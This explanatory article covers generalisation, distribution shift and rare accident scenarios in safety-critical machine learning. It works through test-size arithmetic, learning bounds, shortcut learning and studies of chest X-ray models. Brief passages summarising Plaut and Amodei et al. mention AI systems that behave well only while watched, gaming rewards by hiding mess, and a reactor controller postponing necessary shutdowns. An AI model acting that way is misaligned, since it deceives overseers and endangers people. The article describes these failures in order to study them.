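# Generalisation and the Safety of Machine Learning Models in Unseen Accident Scenarios

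## Generalisation, distribution shift and accident scenarios

Generalisation, in machine learning, is how well a trained model performs on cases that were not in its training data. It matters especially when a model helps to prevent accidents. Accidents are rare and no two are alike, so a model that helps to run a reactor or drive a car will eventually face one that its developers never saw. The developers have to judge in advance how the model will act, based on its behaviour in other situations.

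### Training and testing

A machine learning model is a mathematical function f that turns an input x, such as a camera image or a row of instrument readings, into an output, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "coolant leak". The function contains adjustable numbers, the parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that pair each input with its correct output y, the label. A training algorithm then changes the parameters little by little to shrink the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The average loss over the n training examples is the training error:

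training error = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low training error does not by itself show that a model will generalise, because the model can reach it by memorising the training data. *Generalization*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two students who prepare from past exam papers. One memorises every answer and scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but cannot answer new ones. The other learns the patterns and scores about 90% whether the questions are old or new. Large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so they are capable of pure memorisation, yet in practice they often generalise well.

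A model's generalisation error is its average loss over an endless supply of new cases from the training distribution, p(x, y), which describes the process that produced the training cases and how often it produces each kind. Developers cannot measure this error directly, so they estimate it with a held-out test. They set aside some cases from the same source before training, then measure the finished model's error on them. The uncertainty of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 10,000 cases by the usual approximation and about 15,000 by a stricter bound, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*. A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who choose their next model based on the last score have begun to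 fit the test too.

A held-out test result is an average, so it can almost completely hide how a model performs in rare events. Suppose accidents make up one in 100,000 of the cases a system meets. A held-out test of 15,000 cases will most likely contain no accidents. A model that fails in every accident and nowhere else has an error rate of 0.001%, which would be an excellent benchmark result.

The average also applies to only one distribution. All the arithmetic above assumes that training, test and later cases are drawn independently from the same p(x, y), which statisticians call the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Without this or some other assumption about how later cases relate to earlier ones, a held-out score provides no evidence about performance on the later cases. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National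 Academies, describes a racing drone trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward) that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The report adds that human champions easily outflew the learned controllers after the track was altered slightly.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases met in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected half a dozen names for this idea in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and found papers that used the same name with incompatible meanings. The definitions below follow theirs, with p for the training distribution and q for the distribution in use. p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct, given that input.

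In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model fitted its rule to photographs. In mild cases developers can correct for the change by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. The correction fails for inputs that never occur in training, such as a kind of accident missing from the data, because p(x) is then zero and the weight infinite.

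**Label shift** occurs when q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Some labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, influenza causes the same symptoms in January and July but is much more common in January. The change in frequency also alters p(y|x). Suppose a set of symptoms appears in 90% of patients with influenza and 10% of those without. If half the patients at a clinic have influenza, a patient with these symptoms has it with probability 90%. If only 1% have influenza, the probability falls to about 8%. Developers cause label shift themselves when they fill half a training set with simulated accidents to give the model enough examples to learn from. Unless they correct for it, the model will raise far too many alarms.

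In **concept shift**, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) while q(x) = p(x), so the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers for them change. For example, an article about a city council is local news to a newspaper in that city but not to one abroad (adapted from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, 2025). Moreno-Torres and colleagues rated concept shift the hardest of the three types of shift. They left aside cases in which p(x) and p(y|x) both change, which they considered impossible to solve at the time.

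Concept shift is difficult partly because the inputs may show no sign of it. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, a classifier would receive the same pictures as before and mislabel all of them. More generally, two joint distributions of inputs and labels that have the same input distribution cannot be told apart from the inputs alone (Tasche, 2023). Telling them apart requires either new labels or an assumption about what can change.

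A related term applies to single cases. A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never.

### Hazards, accident scenarios and operational domains

In safety engineering, harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. A hazard is a potential source of harm, but ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses a narrower definition that covers only harm from malfunctions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued for the broader definition in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, partly because a driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road even when every component works as designed.

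An accident scenario is a sequence of events that leads to harm unless the system or its operators respond correctly. Hot water under pressure is a hazard, for example, while a pipe cracking and a backup pump then failing to start is an accident scenario. Engineers often describe scenarios at two levels of detail. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes logical scenarios, which give ranges, such as driving between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with some rain, from concrete scenarios, which fix a starting value for every parameter. One logical scenario therefore contains an unlimited number of concrete ones, so testers can run only a sample.

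The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For cars, the definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Aviation has adopted the concept, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely within its declared operational domain. The whole argument for a system's safety depends on this boundary, because the evidence covers only environments like those the designers considered.

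The domain's boundary is hard to define. Listing the parameters and their ranges is the easier part, according to Christensen and colleagues. Parameters also constrain one another, as when a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. These constraints are almost impossible to write down beforehand when they depend on something as complicated as weather. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and Christensen (2026) add that EASA expects one domain for the whole system and another for its learned component, but does not tell developers how to define either.

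The operational domain also differs from what the model has learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain the gap with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational domain, so the detector's safety assurance does not cover it. The assurance does cover a rare European sign, but the model may never learn that sign if only a few training images show it. Accidents tend to be in the same position as the rare European sign. For example, a tyre bursting at speed is well within the operational domain of a motorway driving system but almost absent from records of ordinary motorway driving.

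### Why accident data are scarce

As safety engineering reduces accidents, it leaves less accident data for a learning algorithm to train on. The fatality risk of commercial jet flights in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Hodge and colleagues point out that other accident data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect. Engineers would not, for example, melt a reactor core to obtain labelled examples. Even a training set that represents normal operation well may contain too few of the cases that matter most, and standards require failure rates far lower than a test set of ordinary size can confirm.

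Developers fill the gap with simulation, which regulators accept within limits. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and would set credibility criteria for the simulation tools (UN News, 2026). The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026).

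Simulated data differs from real data, and a held-out test set from the same simulator shares its faults. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture. The textbook does not name the company or give figures, so the story is more an illustration than evidence. Simulated accidents are also limited to the kinds that somebody thought to simulate.

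### Surface and structural differences

How far a new case differs from the training data matters less than whether the difference changes the correct response. A surface difference changes only how a case looks, so it should not affect the model's response. A structural difference changes what produces the case in a way that alters the correct response, whether or not the case looks different. The model should detect this kind of difference if its inputs make that possible. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar division for systems trained by reinforcement learning: nightfall changes what the sensors record, whereas a loss of tyre grip changes how the car moves.

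Appearance and correct response can each stay the same or change, which gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | Same correct response | Different correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Looks the same | A small coolant leak in a reactor gives almost the same readings as a leak in the training data. The usual procedure applies. | The readings match that familiar leak, but the water is escaping through a ruptured steam generator tube. Operators must isolate that generator. |
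| Looks different | A pedestrian crosses at night in heavy rain, and the training images show only dry days. The car should brake as usual. | A power cut has darkened the traffic lights, and a police officer is directing cars by hand. The car should follow the officer. |

The table does not correspond exactly to the three kinds of distribution shift. Both road examples can be covariate shift, because the scenes are new but the rule that links scenes to correct actions has not changed. Yet the rainy night requires a response that the model has already learned, while the police officer requires one that it may never have had the chance to learn.

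The ruptured tube is the hardest case, and its difficulty depends on the instruments. A model returns one output, or one set of probabilities, for a given input, so training cannot teach it to separate two accidents that produce identical readings but need different responses. A radiation monitor on the steam line might separate them if the model receives its reading. Sometimes a longer history of readings helps instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) points out that in traffic-signal control, the same count of waiting vehicles can precede very different traffic over the next few minutes, and data from the preceding minutes may help predict which will follow. If no further information is available, the remaining option is an action acceptable in both accidents.

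A model must ignore harmless visual changes and respond to dangerous ones, and these two demands conflict. Developers can train a model to disregard changes in brightness or texture, but a faint sheen on the asphalt may be the only visible sign of ice. The model cannot tell from the size of a visual change whether it is harmless.

Most cases in held-out tests come from the top left of the table. Testers can construct cases for the rest of the table, but only ones they have thought of, and a model may pass these by using a rule that fits the known cases and fails elsewhere. Anyone who must approve such a system therefore has to judge what they can infer about unknown scenarios from good behaviour in known ones.

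## Why generalisation is put first among safety problems

Some researchers regard that judgement as the central difficulty in making machine learning safe, and they rank generalisation above other safety problems. They support this ranking by listing what worries safety engineers about learned models and showing that almost every item depends on generalisation. They also ask why a system that behaved well in training would later cause harm.

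### Tracing safety concerns to generalisation

Traditional safety engineering looks for root causes. If a brake fails because a seal leaked, engineers can redesign the seal. Failures of a trained model can't be traced in this way, because its behaviour comes from correlations in data, and no engineer chose those correlations individually. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* proposes examining four conditions that control how well a model generalises: the training error, the complexity of the set of functions that the training algorithm can choose from, the number of training examples, and how well those examples represent the problem. The paper then matches nine known safety concerns to these conditions.

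| Concern | What goes wrong | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate sample | The data do not cover the problem | Number and suitability of examples |
| Distribution shift | The problem changes and the data no longer represent it | Suitability of examples |
| Missing long tail | The data lack very rare events | Number and suitability of examples |
| Brittleness | An irrelevant change in the input leads to a wrong output | Complexity, suitability of examples |
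| Unreliable confidence | The model is often confident when it is wrong | Complexity, suitability of examples |
| Wrong metrics | Developers optimise a measure that does not suit the task | Complexity, training error |
| Poor labels | Labels are wrong or leave out needed information | Training error |
| Mixed training and test data | Test cases are not independent of the training cases | The IID assumption |
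| Incomprehensible behaviour | Nobody can explain the model's outputs causally | None of these |

Unsuitable examples contribute to five of the nine concerns. Condurache therefore ranks good data above good design and recommends that developers keep collecting data throughout a system's life.

Some rows support the argument better than others. Distribution shift and the missing long tail are generalisation problems on any definition. Wrong metrics fit poorly, because a model can generalise perfectly on a measure its developers should not have chosen. For example, a plain error rate counts a false alarm and an undetected pedestrian equally. Incomprehensible behaviour, in the last row, is a larger exception than its position suggests. Condurache concedes that developers can do little about it, but investigators need to know why a model failed before they can judge whether a correction will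 prevent the next accident.

### The sample-size bound

Learning theory, the mathematical study of when training succeeds, explains why these conditions matter. Its simplest result concerns a training algorithm that chooses from a finite set H of candidate functions, called hypotheses. A hypothesis is bad if its true error rate is above ε, the highest rate the developers will accept. A bad hypothesis could still get every training case right by luck, and the derivation gives the number of training cases, m, needed to make this unlikely.

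1. A bad hypothesis gets a single random case right with probability below 1 − ε.
2. If the cases are independent, it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them gets every case right is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
4. The developers choose a small probability δ that they are willing to risk. Requiring |H|·e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives the bound:

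m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the developers can be at least 1 − δ confident that any hypothesis that fits all of them has a true error rate of at most ε.

A simple model with twenty on/off settings has 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million, so ln|H| is about 13.9. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. An error rate of 1% therefore requires 100 × 16.86, or about 1,690 examples, and an error rate of 0.1% requires ten times as many. Increasing the model's complexity raises this requirement much less than demanding greater accuracy. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 70 examples at the 1% level, while halving the permitted error doubles the requirement.

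The bound is far too pessimistic for large neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples for a 1% error rate. Networks of that size often do well with a small fraction of that number. Theorists have refined the bound by replacing |H| with other measures of complexity, including some that depend on the data and the training algorithm, and by allowing for errors on the training set. Condurache points out that the refined versions still depend on the same conditions.

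These guarantees also depend on the IID assumption that training cases and later cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and this assumption matters more for accidents. The risk δ covers the chance of an unlucky sample from the right distribution, but not the chance of sampling from the wrong one. The formula therefore assumes suitability, the condition behind five of the nine concerns, and cannot measure it. The National Academies note that statistical guarantees of this kind "make assumptions that are violated in practice".

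Under covariate shift, the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same, and the effect of a violation can be calculated. Let K be the largest value of q(x)/p(x), the ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. The error rate in use can be as high as K·ε. If some inputs become 1,000 times more common, a guarantee of at most 0.1% error in training allows an error rate of up to 100% in use. These results support the view that data are central to safety, but the guarantee does not cover kinds of accident missing from the training distribution, and the weighting correction for covariate shift does not work for them either.

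### Good behaviour in training, bad behaviour in use

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, reasons that developers presumably would not release a system that behaved badly in training. If the system then behaves badly in use, the likely explanation is a distribution shift, meaning some difference between the two environments. Plaut calls the resulting errors misgeneralisation. The term covers X-ray models that do worse at new hospitals and chatbots whose safeguards fail against cleverly worded requests. It also covers a system that behaves well only while people are watching, because the end of supervision is itself a change of environment.

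The argument would matter less if developers could prevent distribution shift or make it harmless. Plaut considers three ways to do so and rejects each as a complete solution:

- **Train on every situation.** The world keeps changing, so a system may meet situations that were not even possible when its developers trained it.
- **Train the system always to generalise correctly.** Sometimes the training data do not determine what is correct. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered work surface and then finds a vase in its way. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.
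- **Supervise the system constantly.** There may soon be too many systems for people to watch, and people may react too slowly. A second AI system could do the watching, but it could misgeneralise too.

This is why Plaut's own research concerns agents that notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

Plaut also concedes several exceptions. A fault may have occurred too rarely in training for anyone to notice it, or the developers may have noticed it and accepted it. Agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together. Most technical privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. Plaut claims only that generalisation is one useful way to look at safety.

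The exception for rare faults is the important one for accident scenarios. Suppose tyre bursts are equally rare on the roads where developers gathered their data and the roads where customers drive. There is no distribution shift, so a failure to handle a burst tyre does not count as misgeneralisation in this account. Yet a model that handles this new case badly has still failed to generalise in the usual machine learning sense. A large share of accidents may be of this type, so generalisation can be the main problem even where distribution shift is not.

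The argument also risks being true by definition, because no two situations are identical and an investigator can always find some difference from training to blame for a failure. A fairer test is whether that difference caused the failure. Investigators could replay the incident in simulation with the suspected feature restored to what it was in training. If the model still fails, the fault was probably already present under training conditions.

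### How much testing a rare failure requires

Plaut's starting point, that the system behaved well before its release, is hard to establish when failures are rare. A model that fails with probability p in each trial will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a model failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so

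n ≈ 3/p

This is the sample-size bound with |H| = 1, because a finished model is a single hypothesis. The rule assumes that the model never fails during the test. If it fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/p.

The National Academies give an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy of the system about 340,000 years.

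The difficulty of confirming very low failure rates by testing is older than modern machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ordinary programs for uses such as aircraft control, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. That target implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the program running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

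Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging records, since a program usually fails less often as programmers remove its faults. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. This works well if the versions fail independently, but nobody can confirm independence at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

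A calculation that assumes two components fail independently can be badly wrong if their failures are even slightly related. If each fails once in 10,000 uses, independent components will fail together once in 100 million uses. If the second instead fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, they will fail together once in a million uses. Two models trained on the same data may well share more failures than that, because neither has learned from the scenarios the data leaves out.

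Road vehicles have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it still takes a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared self-driving cars with American drivers, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is at least as low. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance.

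Estimating the actual death rate takes longer still. To estimate it to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

These figures apply to deaths. Crashes and injuries are far more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on those measures. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about 46 days. But the public would be sharing the road with those cars before the evidence existed, and after each software update it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

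When safety engineers discussed the RAND result on an email list, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the test cars must drive in the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often in each. A million miles on dry suburban roads provide very little evidence about safety on icy mountain passes. Test mileage therefore still depends on the IID assumption, however large the fleet.

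### How an average conceals a rare scenario

Testers can avoid much of this effort if they know which scenario to worry about, because they can then test it directly. An overall error rate will not point them to it. Suppose a driving model gets 0.1% of ordinary cases wrong. One scenario, such as a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road, makes up 1 case in 10,000, and the model handles it wrongly half the time. The overall error rate is

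0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 50% ≈ 0.105%

If the model handled this scenario as well as all the others, its error rate would be 0.1%. Random testing would need roughly 1.5 million cases to distinguish the two figures, but 100 staged examples of the scenario would produce about 50 failures and clearly reveal the problem.

The same arithmetic affects which model the developers choose. Suppose model A gets 0.09% of ordinary cases wrong and fails every time in the rare scenario, giving it an overall error rate of 0.1%. Model B never fails in the rare scenario but gets 0.105% of ordinary cases wrong, so its overall rate is about 0.105%. A developer who goes by the overall rate will choose A. Training has a similar bias, because it minimises average loss. The National Academies describe statistical learning as tending to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

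Once an accident begins, the scenario frequencies that made the model's average accuracy look good no longer apply. For the few seconds in which a car is coming the wrong way, every case the model sees is from that scenario, and its error rate is 50%. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who served on the National Academies committee, said machine learning researchers have generally concentrated on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

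### Disputes over the ranking

Condurache and Plaut base their case for putting generalisation first on how learned models work. Neither counts accidents by cause, so they have no statistics to show which problem does the most harm. Other researchers accept much of the reasoning but start with a different problem. Some of these disagreements come from unclear terms, but others affect what developers should do.

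#### Errors on familiar cases

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) disputed both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks outside them. Safety standards set a tolerable failure rate for each critical function, which in aviation ranges from about one failure in 1,000 hours for the least critical functions to one in a billion for the most critical. The best image classifiers of the time failed much more often, even on pictures like those in their training data. On ImageNet, a widely used test of object recognition, their first guess was right less than 90% of the time. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest aviation level. Lohn concluded that AI's poor reliability was a more immediate problem than the difficulty of testing it.

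The National Academies similarly compare a 97.0% score on ImageNet with the 99.9999999% expected of a safety-critical system, and conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The 97.0% appears to be a lenient score, because it counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses.

Both comparisons are rough, because one misread image seldom causes an accident. A car's camera records the same pedestrian in many successive images, and the car may also have radar. But even a perfect score on ImageNet's standard test would not establish that a model is safe. The test has 50,000 images, so by the 3/p rule a perfect score would show only that the error rate was below about 0.006%.

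Lohn then tested five standard networks outside the familiar limits by altering 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of the image, each at ten strengths. The networks' accuracy mostly declined gradually. Published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, showed a similar pattern. It got 3–13% of words wrong in clearly read speech, 8–23% in accented speech and 22–43% in noisy recordings. Human transcribers got 5–13%, 5–22% and 12–31% wrong, respectively.

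These results are evidence against sudden collapse, but only for surface differences. Blurring a photo of a dog or changing a speaker's accent does not change the correct answer. None of the tests required a response that the model had not already learned, whereas an unfamiliar accident might.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. A model's error on new but familiar cases is generalisation error by the standard definition, so Condurache could cite the high failure rates as support. Lohn also wrote that a low failure rate in the real operating environment matters more than on test data. The dispute still has practical consequences, because if most failures happen in familiar conditions, a device that warns of unfamiliar conditions will miss most failures. Developers would then do better to add backup sensors and design the rest of the system to tolerate mistakes.

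#### Missing specifications and the wider system

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, starts instead from the difference between conventional software and machine learning. Safety assurance for conventional software begins with a specification of what the program should do for every input. Engineers then trace each requirement through the design to code that they can inspect and test. Adelard argues that both parts of this process break down for machine learning.

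Developers tend to use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. If they could define the right output for every possible camera image, they could probably program it directly. The training data serve as the specification instead, and may not match what the designers intended. A trained network also has no identifiable part that carries out a given requirement, so engineers cannot fix an error by correcting a line of code. They have to change the data or the training, which can alter the model's behaviour on every input and introduce new errors, so they must repeat all the tests.

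The test durations calculated by Butler and Finelli are a more serious obstacle for learned models than for ordinary software. Nobody can test either for a million years, but engineers can also rely on inspecting the design of ordinary software. Adelard expects confidence in a trained model to rest largely on testing it as a black box. A model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so success on both does not guarantee success on an input between them.

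Missing specifications and poor generalisation are to some extent the same problem. When designers have not said what the system should do in an accident, the model extrapolates from its examples. Adelard treats the missing instruction as the problem, while Condurache would point to the missing examples. But the specification has to come first in one respect, because nobody can say that a model generalised badly without knowing what the right response was. If experts disagree about when operators should shut down a damaged plant, more data will not show whether the model chose correctly.

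Condurache and Adelard disagree over where safety should come from. Condurache concludes that, with proper care over data and development, machine learning "can definitely be used for safety-critical applications". Adelard thinks a learned component cannot feasibly be as reliable as conventional software at present, except perhaps in the simplest applications. A fallible model can still be useful, because British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and the model may help with this, for example by guiding a robot so that workers avoid exposure to radiation. But the safety argument must then rest on the whole system, including the operators and the equipment that limits what the model can do.

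According to Frueh, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they achieve the safety they need, whereas machine learning researchers aim for a model that generalises to every environment. These aims compete for a developer's limited budget, because money spent on making a model cope with snow cannot also be spent on a system that reliably keeps the car parked when it snows.

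#### Wrong objectives

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed distribution shift as one of five problems that could lead a learning system to cause accidents. They illustrated all five with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for a tidy office by covering up the mess.
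- **Scalable oversight:** people can check the robot's work only occasionally, so it has to guess which stray objects somebody still wants.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift:** the robot applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor, where the same methods are dangerous.

Generalisation covers more than the last of these. Amodei and colleagues trace the oversight problem to "bad extrapolations from limited samples", which is a generalisation failure. Safe exploration fits less well, because the harm can happen during training, before there is the good record that Plaut's argument assumes.

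The first two problems are the clearest counterexamples. Both arise because the designer gave the system the wrong objective, and Amodei and colleagues point out that such an objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Plaut's reasoning still applies when the mistake does no damage until the system faces a new situation, as when a robot trained in empty rooms encounters a vase for the first time, but not when the objective was harmful from the start and nobody noticed. If engineers reward a reactor controller only for steady power output, for example, it might learn to postpone every shutdown, including necessary ones, and do so consistently in accidents it had never seen. More varied training data would not help, because every new example would carry the same faulty reward.

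## Different rules that fit the same training data

A model can also fail in an accident even when its objective is sound and every label is correct, because more than one rule almost always fits the training data. Two rules may agree on every case in the training set and the held-out test set but give opposite answers in an accident. This can happen even if each instrument reading appeared thousands of times in training and only the combination is new.

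### An example with two features

Suppose engineers train a model to recognise coolant leaks in a reactor from two yes/no readings: whether pressure is falling in the cooling circuit, and whether humidity is rising in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. In every leak in the training data, a pipe broke inside the containment, so pressure fell and escaping steam made the air humid. In every other training case, neither happened.

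A rule must give an answer for each of the four combinations of readings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training data contain only two of the combinations. They fix two of the answers and leave 2² = 4 rules that make no mistakes:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Both A and B | Neither | Only A (pressure falls) | Only B (humidity rises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
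| B | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| A and B | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A or B | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

If a steam generator tube ruptures, coolant escapes into the steam pipes instead of the containment, so pressure falls while humidity stays normal. Two of the four rules then give no alarm. If an unrelated hot-water pipe bursts in the containment, humidity rises without any loss of coolant, and two rules give a false alarm. Only the first rule is right both times. All four score 100% on a held-out test, however large, because the test contains only the same two combinations of pressure and humidity as the training data.

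The number of rules that fit the data grows very quickly with the number of features. If there are k yes/no features and the data contain m of their 2^k combinations, 2^(2^k − m) rules fit. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and data that cover 1,000 of them still leave 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million. Most of these are extremely complicated, and training tends not to produce them, which is partly why machine learning works. But a preference for simple rules doesn't help to choose between "pressure is falling" and "humidity is rising", because they are equally simple.

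Chance can determine which of the two rules a model learns. Suppose each reading is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the model's output is w₁·A + w₂·B, where a positive output means a leak. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the output is +1 for leaks and −1 otherwise, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. Because A and B are equal in every training case, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

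- One training run starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3. Training adds 0.4 to each, giving 0.9 and 0.1.
- Another starts at w₁ = −0.3 and w₂ = 0.5 and finishes at 0.1 and 0.9.

For the ruptured tube, A is +1 and B is −1. Both models had perfect scores, but the first outputs 0.8, which is an alarm, and the second outputs −0.8.

Training also gives more influence to whichever feature has the stronger signal. Suppose the humidity readings are +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, and both weights start at zero. Each adjustment now changes w₂ twice as much as w₁, and training stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. Humidity supplies 0.8 of the output and pressure 0.2, so the model misses the ruptured tube every time.

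*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) demonstrated this preference with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures matched the label. Each test set kept the match for one picture and randomised the other three. A standard neural network scored 99.8% when the digit still matched and about 50%, no better than guessing, when any other picture did. It had learned to use only a few pixels of the digit, the easiest of the four pictures to tell apart.

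### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature, like the humidity reading above, that predicts the right answer in training but does not make that answer right. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* lists older names for this problem, including the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where researchers can compare hospitals.

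#### Pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

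| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The scores were significantly lower elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the tests of the single-hospital models on the Indiana data, which included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

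Much of the large apparent improvement in the combined model's score, 0.931, came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861 on the combined test. That rule is useless within a single hospital, where the combined model scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), about the same as the models trained on one hospital. Pooling the data may have helped a little in Indiana, but the held-out score greatly overstated how well the model would do there.

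Zech and colleagues then checked whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but they fell with all four unequal training sets. A developer who chose between these models by held-out AUC would have picked the one that did worst at a new hospital.

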